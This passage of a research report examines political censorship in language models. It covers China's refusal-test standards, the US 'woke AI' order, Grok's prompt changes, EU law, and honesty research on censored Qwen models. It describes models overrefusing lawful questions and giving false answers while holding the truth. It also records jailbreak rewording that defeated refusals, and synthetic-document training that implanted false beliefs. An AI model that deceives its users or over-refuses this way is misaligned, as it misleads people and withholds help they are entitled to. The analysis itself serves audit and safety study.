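Regulation can also lead to refusals by making companies cautious. Liu and colleagues point out that a company facing vague rules risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a lawful one. It would therefore refuse broadly, even if its model could tell criticism from mobilisation. The refusals of solitary criticism fit this account well, but nobody has checked it against a company's internal decisions.

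Training data provides a third explanation. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public training set, for text that overlapped with material scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the material in place.

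Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 extra pre-training on such text to see what effect it has. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on scripted news answered no and used the phrase "people's democracy".

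The effect also appears outside China and in non-Chinese models. A study of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, found that commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's language where the state controlled the media more tightly. Messing, one of the study's authors, has since repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. Among nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

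All of this concerns favourable answers rather than refusals. Training on state newspapers can lead a model to praise a policy, but the newspapers contain few examples of an assistant declining to answer. If they don't report a protest, a model might lack information about it, but R1's written reasoning shows that it often had information about the topics its answers avoided.

Comparisons between languages also suggest that training data is not the main cause of refusals. If Chinese text were responsible, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and US models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the increase in refusals for requests set in China was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models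 deflected more in Chinese.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports something similar for Taiwan. On ten questions, a DeepSeek model gave five acceptable answers in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that its developers deliberately aimed Beijing's account at foreign readers, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament who scored most of the answers himself, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. His Chinese questions were in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses and mainland China does not, so the model may have drawn on Taiwanese text to answer them. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which Western models' self-censorship in simplified Chinese disappeared in traditional characters.

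Regulation is most likely the main cause of the Chinese models' extra refusals about China, though cautious companies may have extended them further than the law required. Training data better explains slanted answers, especially in models from companies that no Chinese regulator supervises. These tests can't prove either explanation because they measure only the models' outputs. A researcher could learn more from an open-weight model by comparing the base version, the finished version and the company's own service. Refusals that appear in the finished version but not in the base version must come from later training, although the comparison would not show why the company trained the model that way.

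### What an audit should measure

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, deflections rose from 2% of political answers in English to 23% in Chinese, and counting them as failures to help widened the gap between requests set in China and those set elsewhere. Auditors should therefore record whether the user got the help or information requested, in every language that the model's users speak. (The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary.)

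Noels and colleagues identified omissions by comparing models with one another. For example, if most models mentioned that a politician faced accusations of war crimes and one did not, they counted that as an omission. This method scales well to thousands of people, but it fails when most models leave out the same fact. For a small number of important events, an auditor would do better to have historians specify in advance what an adequate answer must contain.

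False answers are harder to interpret than refusals. In Pan and Xu's tests, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The error could be deliberate, but language models often generate false biographies of people who are poorly covered in their training data. An auditor could test this by asking about equally well-known people who are not politically sensitive and checking whether the answers are false as often.

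Some answers are complete, fluent and on topic but still serve a censor's aims. *DeepSeek for healthcare* (2026) reports that when asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek defended the suppression of protesting parents and limits on press coverage, on the grounds that false information might cause panic. Neither a count of refusals nor a keyword search would flag this answer. Someone has to read it and judge the position it takes, preferably alongside the model's answer about a similar case in another country.

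Censorship also depends on the task. R1 censored direct questions, but *R1dacted* found no censorship when the model summarised or translated nearly 2,000 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. Models can also refuse requests with no obvious political content. DeepSeek refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. An audit limited to questions about dissidents and massacres would miss both the uncensored tasks and the unexpected refusals.

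CrowdStrike, a security company, claimed in 2025 that political trigger words make DeepSeek's model write worse computer code. To check this, an auditor could give the model the same programming tasks with a politically sensitive detail, with an irrelevant detail and with no added detail, then count the security flaws in each set. Such a side effect is conceivable. *R1dacted* reports that a model also began to skip its reasoning on some science questions after censored answers about Taiwan were added to its training. Skipped reasoning doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong, though, and the paper did not test for insecure code.

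Auditors also need to find out whether a restriction comes from the model itself or from a filter outside it. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, identical stock replies and refusals that vary in wording. The first two probably come from an outside filter, and the third from the model's training. Testing a downloaded copy of the model alongside the company's website would help confirm this. Tests that ask single questions would still miss some controls. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw censorship of whole conversations and user accounts as well as individual answers.

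A model's refusal rate does not show how easily users can get past its refusals. Liu and colleagues took requests for help with authoritarian tasks that Chinese models had refused in English and used software to reword them, making up to 64 attempts per request. The models then helped in 74.5% of cases. Across all the models tested, those that refused most often were not reliably the hardest to get around. This result is preliminary. Ordinary users will not try 64 versions of a question, so even a weak restriction can keep most of them from an answer. Auditors should therefore report both how often a model refuses and how often rewording gets past its refusals.

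Test questions must also change with events, or developers can train their models to pass a published test while restricting newer subjects. Swapping place names makes this easier, because an auditor can write one new request and set it in any place. In the four-state project, each government could have the shared model tested with requests to petition, criticise or praise all four. If the model helped with requests about three governments but refused those about the fourth, the other three would know which restriction to ask about. The test would also need requests about invented countries, because a model that protected all four governments equally would otherwise seem to have no political preference.

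## Who has already directed these methods at political content?

Laws, technical standards and company statements can sometimes show who wanted a chatbot to refuse a request, such as help with a petition in Shenzhen. An auditor can't learn this from the refusal alone. The most detailed of these sources are official Chinese documents that specify how many test questions a company should collect and what share its model must refuse. Critics also accuse the Trump administration, Elon Musk's company xAI and the European Union of imposing political views on AI, but the three ordered very different things.

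### China's law on public chatbots

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued them, including the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. The same clause also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, so it combines political censorship with restrictions that many democracies would recognise as ordinary safety rules.

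A company is legally responsible for what its service generates. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating or transmitting it, correct the model through further training, and report the content to the authorities. In effect, the law requires companies to filter outputs first and change the model's weights afterwards. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithms.

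The Measures don't apply to research, or to products that the mainland public cannot use. This leaves a company some freedom over the model files it publishes for developers. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

### What a model must refuse, and what it must answer

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the numbers that the Measures lack. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out how companies should test their models before registering them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are subject to these rules, helped draft the standard, along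 with several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight fall under socialist core values and nine under discrimination, and the rest include breaches of copyright, leaks of personal data and unreliable medical advice. Three are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and undermining national unity or social stability. Neither list mentions Tiananmen or any other event. The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in both titles, can mean "safety" or "security", which helps explain why subversion and unreliable medical advice are on the same list.

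To test refusals, a company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company must update the refusal bank at least once a month.

The second question bank prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything about China. It must include at least 20 questions each on the country's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

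To test the content of answers, the company also writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. A refusal would pass this test, but refusing a question in the must-answer bank counts against the model.

Together these tests may encourage narrative steering. A model asked about the party's history may have to answer, and the answer must not harm the national image. An approved account meets both conditions. This could help explain Frank's finding that recent Qwen models rarely refused political questions but kept close to the party's line. It doesn't explain the changes between versions, though, because the 5% limit was in place before Alibaba released the oldest model he tested.

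In the documents, the 5% limit on refusals applies only to the must-answer bank, which the company writes itself. A chatbot could refuse every question about Xi Jinping and still pass, as long as none of those questions were in that bank. News reports have made the limit sound more generous to users. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* describes it as a 5% cap on the questions a chatbot can refuse during the tests.

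### The larger numbers in the press

Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that China's regulator requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline to answer. Roughly half of those refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The published minimums are 2,000 and 500 questions, a tenth of the lower ends of the reported ranges, 20,000 and 5,000. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions in each of 17 categories, so a company could meet the requirement with 60 questions on the three plainly political risks, or 12% of the smallest permitted bank. The regulator may have privately asked companies for more than TC260's published minimums, or companies may have prepared more than they needed to. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the process, so the claim that half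 the refusals are political is less certain than the 95% and 5% limits.

Those limits became less binding in 2025. TC260's document recommended the sizes of the question banks but made the limits obligatory. The newer standard puts both in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text keeps the 90% pass mark for answers and the duty to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it requires models to answer all other questions. In a note on the translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

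Inspections can be harder to pass than the written rules suggest. McMorrow and Hu (2024), in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, reported for the Financial Times that the CAC had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to undergo a review. Officials tested each model on a long list of questions, many of them about political subjects and Xi. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces an account from an employee of a Hangzhou company, who said that a CAC team came to the company's office to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its peers for advice and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

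This is one anonymous employee's account, but it fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that vague rules make companies refuse more than the law demands. A company that does not know why it failed has good reason to add refusals until it passes.

### Which method carries out each requirement

The documents name some methods directly and imply others. The table gives the requirements of the 2025 standard, including the figures in its appendix.

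| Requirement | Method | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep illegal and "unhealthy" content out of training data | Filtering pre-training data | Reject any source in which it exceeds 5% of a sample |
| Make the model's own answers safe | Further training on data labelled for safety | At least 90% of sampled answers free of the 31 risks |
| Refuse extreme questions, answer the rest | Refusal training | At least 95% of one sample refused, at most 5% of the other |
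| Detect forbidden messages from users | Keyword lists and safety classifiers | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| Check answers from a model on the user's device | Output filtering by keyword | Regular updates to the list whenever the device is online |

The standard does not prescribe refusal training by name, so its inclusion here is an inference from the third requirement. The standard does suggest "safety fine-tuning", which means training the finished model further on examples that people have labelled. The labellers must study the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and an auditor must approve every safety label. As in the preference training described earlier, the labels set the training target, and the state has decided what the labellers must know.

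Both documents also define a model's output as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A company that relied on an output filter could therefore fail the 90% test, even if users never saw a forbidden answer. This gives companies a reason to put restrictions into the weights, and may be why DeepSeek's downloadable models have them, though Alibaba's QwQ appears to be an exception.

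The rule on training data could remove far more than the forbidden content. If more than 5% of the sampled material from a website is illegal or unhealthy, the company must reject the whole site. A foreign news site that often criticises the Chinese government could fail this test, and its sports reports would then be excluded too. TC260's document also banned any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. It required companies that build on someone else's model to use one registered with the authorities, which rules out unregistered foreign models.

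The Chinese state supplies approved text to replace what it removes. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus" that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed for training Chinese models. Such text can also affect models from companies that no Chinese regulator supervises. According to Fortune (2026), raters who compared Claude Sonnet's answers in Chinese and English found the Chinese answers more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time.

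Keywords remain important for live services because companies can change them quickly. The 2025 standard sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist values, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies must also suspend users who keep entering forbidden content. TC260 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the newer standard lets each company choose and announce its own.

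Some companies also replace answers after the model has written them. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists saw 01.AI's Yi-large model give an answer critical of Xi, which was then replaced with a refusal. They presume that a keyword list or a classifier triggered the change. Users saw the same behaviour in DeepSeek's chatbot.

Copies of a model that run on a user's own computer are harder to control. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) describes another kind of pressure, built into some of the tests Chinese developers use to measure ability. One question, taken from a mock civil service exam, requires the model to choose the reasoning that shows an argument for Taiwan's independence is invalid. The question nominally tests logic, but a developer who optimises a model for such tests also rewards it for accepting the official premise. That effect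 is in the weights, so unlike a filter, it is present in every copy.

China Media Project points out elsewhere that a developer cannot update a locally run copy with guidance on recent news. The 2025 standard partly closes this gap for companies that put models on customers' devices. It requires the device to check the model's text against a keyword library, fetch updates to that library when it goes online, and keep logs that the user or the system can export. These requirements don't bind someone abroad who downloads open weights and runs them without the company's software.

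The two documents do not list activation steering among the methods for making models safe. This does not rule out its use, but political control in China evidently did not require it.

### What safety research gave China's censors

Keyword lists are much older than language models. McMorrow and Hu compare the classifiers that sort a chatbot's answers to the ones in email spam filters, which are also an old technology. AI safety research gave the censors little they didn't already have for these parts of the system.

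OpenAI had described preference training in 2022, the year before the Interim Measures took effect. A keyword list could block the questions in the refusal bank, but it would probably also block many of the must-answer questions on Chinese history, because both banks would contain some of the same names and dates. A company that has to pass both tests therefore benefits from methods that teach a model to tell similar questions apart. Research on reducing mistaken refusals helps particularly with the 5% limit.

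Still, this does not show that the censorship depended on safety research. Every company that sells a chatbot has to train it to follow instructions, with or without regulation. In *R1dacted*, ordinary training on 30 censored answers was enough to add a political restriction. Without better refusal methods, China would most likely have had cruder chatbots or approved fewer. The research probably helped Chinese companies censor their chatbots while keeping them more useful.

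This drawback matters to Chinese officials too. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but that some officials worry about over-regulating and falling behind the United States. More precise censorship would ease this conflict between control and competitiveness.

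The same documents show that a state can treat political and catastrophic risks very differently. TC260 asked companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it set no pass mark for any of these dangers and named none of them among the 31 risks.

Other governments seem to be following China, though their efforts are less well documented. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention, or of national models built to suit a government's agenda, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. The reports establish that these governments are interested, but they describe no rules as specific as China's question banks, so it's harder to link these governments' efforts to a particular method.

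### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has examined the politics of other countries' models as well as its own. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments had been asking Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English to measure how closely the answers matched Beijing's positions. Two weeks after that report, President Trump went beyond measurement and set political conditions for the models the government buys.

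Donald Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma.

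The case for the order is that taxpayers should not have to pay for a model that puts a political programme ahead of accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. That was a real failure, and a government that wants historical pictures has good reason to avoid such a product. Companies can still sell other models to private customers under the order.

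Critics object to who decides what counts as neutral. Ball and Hackemann see the removal of instructions about DEI as an example of the administration pressing companies to adapt their models to Trump's agenda. The order's wording supports part of this criticism, because it singles out a slant that the president opposes, and a strictly neutral rule would ban all partisan slants without naming one. If an agency read the order broadly, a model could lose a contract for describing the effects of discrimination in terms that many historians accept. But the order's ban on partisan judgments would also apply, on paper, to a model that favoured the administration.

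The order does not prescribe a technical method. It required the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, to write guidance that would let companies comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. In its December 2025 guidance, the office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits, and for a way for users to report answers that break the order's principles. These requirements mostly concern disclosure, and none resembles China's list of questions that a model must refuse.

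A supplier could respond with a separate system prompt for government customers, which would cost almost nothing. It could also retrain its main model, which would make the same change for the public. Retraining would be more serious for free speech, because a condition on government purchases would then work much like a general rule. The text of the order is not evidence that any company did this. To find out, an auditor would have to compare versions of a model from before and after July 2025 and rule out other reasons for a change, including the company's own wish to seem less partisan.

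Safety research added little to what the administration could already do. Companies could already edit system prompts and retrain on new preferences, and officials could use their buying power without understanding either method. The research did make it easier to check whether companies had met the administration's demand, because a buyer can ask for tests of political bias and published specifications.

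### A private owner and his chatbot

Elon Musk could change his chatbot, Grok, without a law or a contract. Ball and Hackemann report that he publicly said he would "fix" Grok's answers that he disagreed with, on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone shifted soon afterwards, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. Musk's statements are unusually good evidence of intent because he said what he disliked before the answers changed.

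Intent is harder to establish in the case of Grok. In May 2025, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts. Ball and Hackemann cite this as a deliberate change to promote Musk's agenda, but xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

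Both accounts attribute the incident to a changed prompt, as xAI admitted, but they differ on who wanted the change. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, which makes the company's explanation convenient but does not prove that he gave the order. Either way, the case shows that one person with access to a system prompt can alter the political answers of a widely used chatbot overnight.

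The method is also crude. Ball and Hackemann blame Grok's antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler partly on an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI apologised in July 2025 and again placed the fault outside the model's weights. It said a change in the surrounding software had added outdated instructions for about 16 hours, and that some of them led Grok to copy the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. The incident suggests that giving a chatbot a moderate political slant with a few sentences of instructions is hard.

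A system prompt is plain text, so xAI needed no safety research to write one. It did need a model that follows instructions, and preference training provides that ability. Chinese companies and xAI therefore both relied on research that made chatbots useful in general, but neither relied on the newer methods for resisting jailbreaks. The new safeguards that xAI promised could help in future because outsiders can see an instruction about South Africa in a published prompt, though they would not see the same preference if the company trained it into the model's weights.

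### The dispute over European rules

The European Union's two main laws in this dispute are the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to act on notices of illegal content. The largest must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harmful effects on elections and public debate. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models. It bans certain manipulative practices and requires the disclosures that Ball and Hackemann want to extend.

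Ball and Hackemann present both laws as protections against the misuse of alignment. In a July 2025 report, however, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee charged that the Digital Services Act compels platforms to censor speech worldwide, because platforms tend to apply a single set of rules to all their users. The European Commission rejects this and replies that national laws and other EU laws, not the Act, determine which speech is illegal.

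The Commission is right about the text, but this only partly answers the objection. A platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and "systemic risk" is a broad term that also covers lawful speech. A cautious company could remove a lawful post to avoid an argument with the regulator, just as a cautious Chinese company could refuse a lawful question. The Act has safeguards against this that the Chinese rules lack. Platforms must give users reasons for removing their posts, let them appeal, and assess risks to freedom of expression. Companies can also challenge the Commission in independent courts. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, it cited misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers, not a failure to remove political posts.

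The charge of censorship is weaker for chatbots, because neither law lists political opinions that a model must refuse to express or sets a minimum share of questions that it must decline. The strongest effect is likely to come through national bans, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. To comply with such a ban, a company could use refusal training, which would affect all users, or a classifier only for users in the country with the ban. The classifier would interfere less with people elsewhere, and the choice is largely up to the company.

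Platforms usually use classifiers to flag posts, then remove those posts or rank them lower in users' feeds. Companies had built these systems for spam, pornography and terrorist videos before the Digital Services Act existed, so European regulators did not depend on research into language models. Better classifiers would still help a platform obey a narrow rule without removing similar but lawful posts.

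## Are honesty and value-learning research harder to misuse?

China's regulators, the White House and Elon Musk all tried to change what models say, and none of them needed to know what the models represented as true. Honesty research compares a model's statements with the model's own representation of the facts, so in principle a censor cannot redirect it by rewriting a rule.

Suppose a model has learned from thousands of accounts that soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and its developer then trains it to say that nobody died. If the specification required that answer, a controllability researcher would count the training as a success, but an honesty researcher would still count it as a failure because the answer conflicts with what the model learned.

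Honesty in this sense still allows refusals. A model that replies "I can't discuss this subject" has not lied, so a perfectly honest model could decline every question about the massacre. But it could not deny the killings or present an approved account as fact while internally representing it as false. Successful honesty research would therefore push a censor from narrative steering towards open refusals, which are easier to notice.

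### Honesty training on censored models

The best evidence that honesty methods work against censorship comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). It studies two Qwen3 models that often make false claims about subjects like Tibet, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they hold the information and have learned to suppress it.

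The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that the larger Qwen model answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. They compiled a list of more than 1,500 facts by collecting 20 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and keeping the facts that recurred and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed. Gemini then scored each Qwen answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

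One of the methods was further training on examples of general honesty, none of which concerned the censored subjects.

| | Qwen3-32B, before and after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 → 52.0 | 17.2 → 40.2 |
| Share of the listed facts mentioned | 44.9% → 55.4% | 14.1% → 52.3% |
| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% → 32.9% | 45.4% → 37.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.0 on the same questions. Across ten pooled answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model gave 26% of the facts before training and 73% after. The training examples could not have taught it those facts, so it must have held them already.

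Honesty training was clearly the best method for the smaller model. For the larger one, several other methods did better, including two that changed only the prompt. Those two also worked on much bigger models, where one raised the score of a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 15.3 to 82.6 and the other raised it to 76.9. No method removed all the false answers from any model.

It is less certain that the training taught honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, though less so than training on the honesty examples. When they kept the same chat questions but used answers written by a DeepSeek model, honesty scores fell. Further training may often weaken the censorship somewhat, but the effect depends on who wrote the answers, even when the subject is not political.

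### Models that can detect their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked each censored model to judge its own earlier answers, presented as if another model had written them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false answers the model labels false and the share of truthful answers it labels truthful. Random guessing would give 50%.

The larger Qwen model scored 86.3% on its own answers, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% on the same ones. The smaller model scored 83.2% on its own answers, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. It is therefore fair to say that the larger model did "nearly as well as an uncensored model". The smaller one caught 95.5% of its false answers but also flagged 29% of its truthful ones. When the researchers asked it directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it scored 34.4%, which is worse than chance.

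The test left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful, which probably made the task easier for every judge. Even so, a developer who trains a model to tell a falsehood may leave it able to recognise that falsehood. This is a problem for a censor who publishes the weights, because anyone can then use the model to judge its answers. It helps people less if they use the company's website, where a filter can block the question before any model judges an answer.

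The researchers preferred questions that drew false answers over questions that a model always refused, so the results are more informative about narrative steering than about refusal. They expect a method that removes refusal from the weights to do best on questions that a model always refuses.

### Who supplies the truth?

The honesty score in this study compares an answer with a list of facts from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, not with what Qwen represents as true. That was sensible because researchers can read a list and cannot read a representation directly, but it means that models from two American companies supplied the standard. A ministry could draw up its own list with a model trained on the People's Daily, and the same software would then give the highest scores to answers that match the approved account.

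An honesty researcher could answer that the ministry would be training a model to repeat approved text, which is not honesty research, and that a test of the model's own judgment might still expose the falsehood. Refusal training is different because it still works as intended when someone changes the list of forbidden questions. The researcher's defence holds only while the model still represents the facts correctly.

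A developer can also change what a model treats as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that treated a false claim as true. It implanted 24 such claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They ranged from invented news to a false law of gravity. The paper then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim under challenge, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

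Most of the implanted claims passed these tests. A model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and asking what it actually believed, changed its answers only slightly. Longer reasoning did not correct them either. A probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones generally labelled the implanted claim true and the original fact false.

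Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity, held up much less well. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five claims about earlier news.

Slocum and colleagues did not try to implant a political account in that study. A claim that nobody died in Beijing in 1989 contradicts a great deal of text, so it would probably be fragile in a model trained on that text, whereas a false account of a protest last month would contradict nothing the model had learned. Censors therefore have the best chance of defeating an honesty test with recent events, or with older ones they removed from the pre-training data. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts,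 and say their results may not apply to whole systems of belief.

(Samuel Marks of Anthropic led the team that implanted the false beliefs and advised the team that tested the censored models. Both projects had safety aims. Control over what a model believes could make a dangerous model easier to contain.)

Even sincere work on truthfulness can add to a developer's power. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) discusses attempts to stop chatbots from flattering users who have convinced themselves of a pseudoscientific theory. One remedy is to give the model better access to established facts and have it contradict the user more often. They point out that people worried about the concentration of power could object that the model and its developer would then be overriding the user's commitments. The objection is weak for a theory of perpetual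 motion and much stronger for a disputed account of a country's history.

### When the authority asks the questions

Casademunt and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and pool the answers to find out what it is hiding. They call this setting "interrogation". A censor could also want this information. For example, a company preparing for an official inspection could look for forbidden facts that its model still contains, and then retrain it.

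Lie detection could also serve as a loyalty test for models. The exam question that China Media Project found, about an argument for Taiwan's independence, checks only whether a model gives the approved answer. A working probe might show whether the model also represents that answer as true. Officials need accurate information, so they could keep an honest version of the model for themselves and give the public one that repeats the approved answers.

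The most worrying use is to extract information about people. An assistant that remembers its conversations may have stored the names of a journalist's sources or of those who attended a meeting. Honesty training of the kind in the Qwen study encourages models to disclose what they have concealed, so it could help an operator obtain those names. Researchers could try to train the model to decline such questions openly, which would still be honest, but that would require refusal training, and the operator would decide whom that training protects.

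These uses are hypothetical. A more immediate example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which Siddiqui and colleagues list among the controls on a finished system. Another program checks the reasoning for signs of a problem and can suppress the answer. Developers want this to catch a model that is planning something harmful. A censor could also use it on a model that behaves like R1, which sometimes mentioned a forbidden topic in its reasoning but not in its answer. Accurate detection gives operators more to act on, whatever their purpose.

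### Whose preferences does value learning collect?

Value learning takes its target from people, whereas honesty research can draw on what the model already represents. The choice of people therefore matters most. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

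Preference training shows how little an authority would have to change. Imagine that 100 judges compare a factual account of a protest with a refusal, and that a share p of them prefer the account. With enough comparisons, the formula given earlier drives the gap between the two scores towards

ln(p / (1 − p))

If 55 of 100 judges prefer the account, the gap is about 0.20 in its favour. If the developer replaces 11 of those 55 with people who prefer the refusal, the share falls to 44% and the gap becomes about −0.24, so the refusal now scores higher. The written instructions, the software and the other 89 judges stay the same.

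A gap that small would change the finished model only a little, partly because of the penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. If the developer replaced enough judges that 90 of the 100 preferred the refusal, the gap would be about 2.2 in the refusal's favour. An outsider who read the instructions would find nothing wrong in either case.

Supporters of value learning can reply that this is an argument for a fair sample of judges. Ball and Hackemann welcome research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent many groups' values instead of one average. An open survey with a published method would make it harder for an authority to slip in its own preferences. It would not help much where people are afraid to express a preference, or where most of them want the government to silence a minority. In the second case, the method could capture the majority's values accurately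 and produce a model that enforces them on the minority.

### Why the categories overlap

Preference training is both a form of value learning and one of the standard ways to produce refusals. A funder who wanted to support value learning and avoid control methods would not know which category preference training belongs in.

Siddiqui and colleagues propose a different division, in which capability control is a separate goal from alignment. They say alignment depends on context, because a request that is acceptable in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere. Capability control sets hard limits that apply in every context, even when people try to get round them. For instance, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would stay forbidden however the user explained the request.

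They distinguish alignment from control by purpose, and acknowledge that many alignment methods are easy to adapt for control. Their survey of control methods includes refusal training, preference training and activation steering. They also suspect that control causes most of the performance loss from safety training, and that alignment proper causes little of it. This conjecture is hard to test because developers usually pursue both goals in the same round of training.

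For a funder worried about censorship, the proposal's hard limits have one clear advantage. They need a definition of what they forbid, and a public body can publish a short list of dangerous capabilities and vote on it. But a censor also wants limits that ignore context. Sensitivity to context lets a historian get an answer about a massacre, but Siddiqui and colleagues treat it as a weakness because attackers disguise harmful requests as educational ones.

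They also answer the objection that nobody can remove knowledge completely from a large model. They argue that making the knowledge hard to recover is still worthwhile because most attackers have limited resources. Most citizens who want to know about a protest also have limited resources, so the same methods could keep them from learning about it from the model.

Jha and colleagues reject the idea that "alignment" names a single goal at all. They ask of each use of the word what is being aligned, and to what, and find three main answers:

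- Task reliability: the model's measurable behaviour matches its developer's intentions.
- Social judiciousness: AI systems, as people actually use them, avoid making society worse by some outside standard.
- Takeover avoidance: very capable future systems do not pursue goals that put them beyond human control.

A chatbot that denies a massacre on its developer's orders is aligned in the sense of task reliability. Most people outside the government would say it fails the test of social judiciousness, although officials could say it passes by using social stability as their standard. Takeover avoidance is almost irrelevant to this case.

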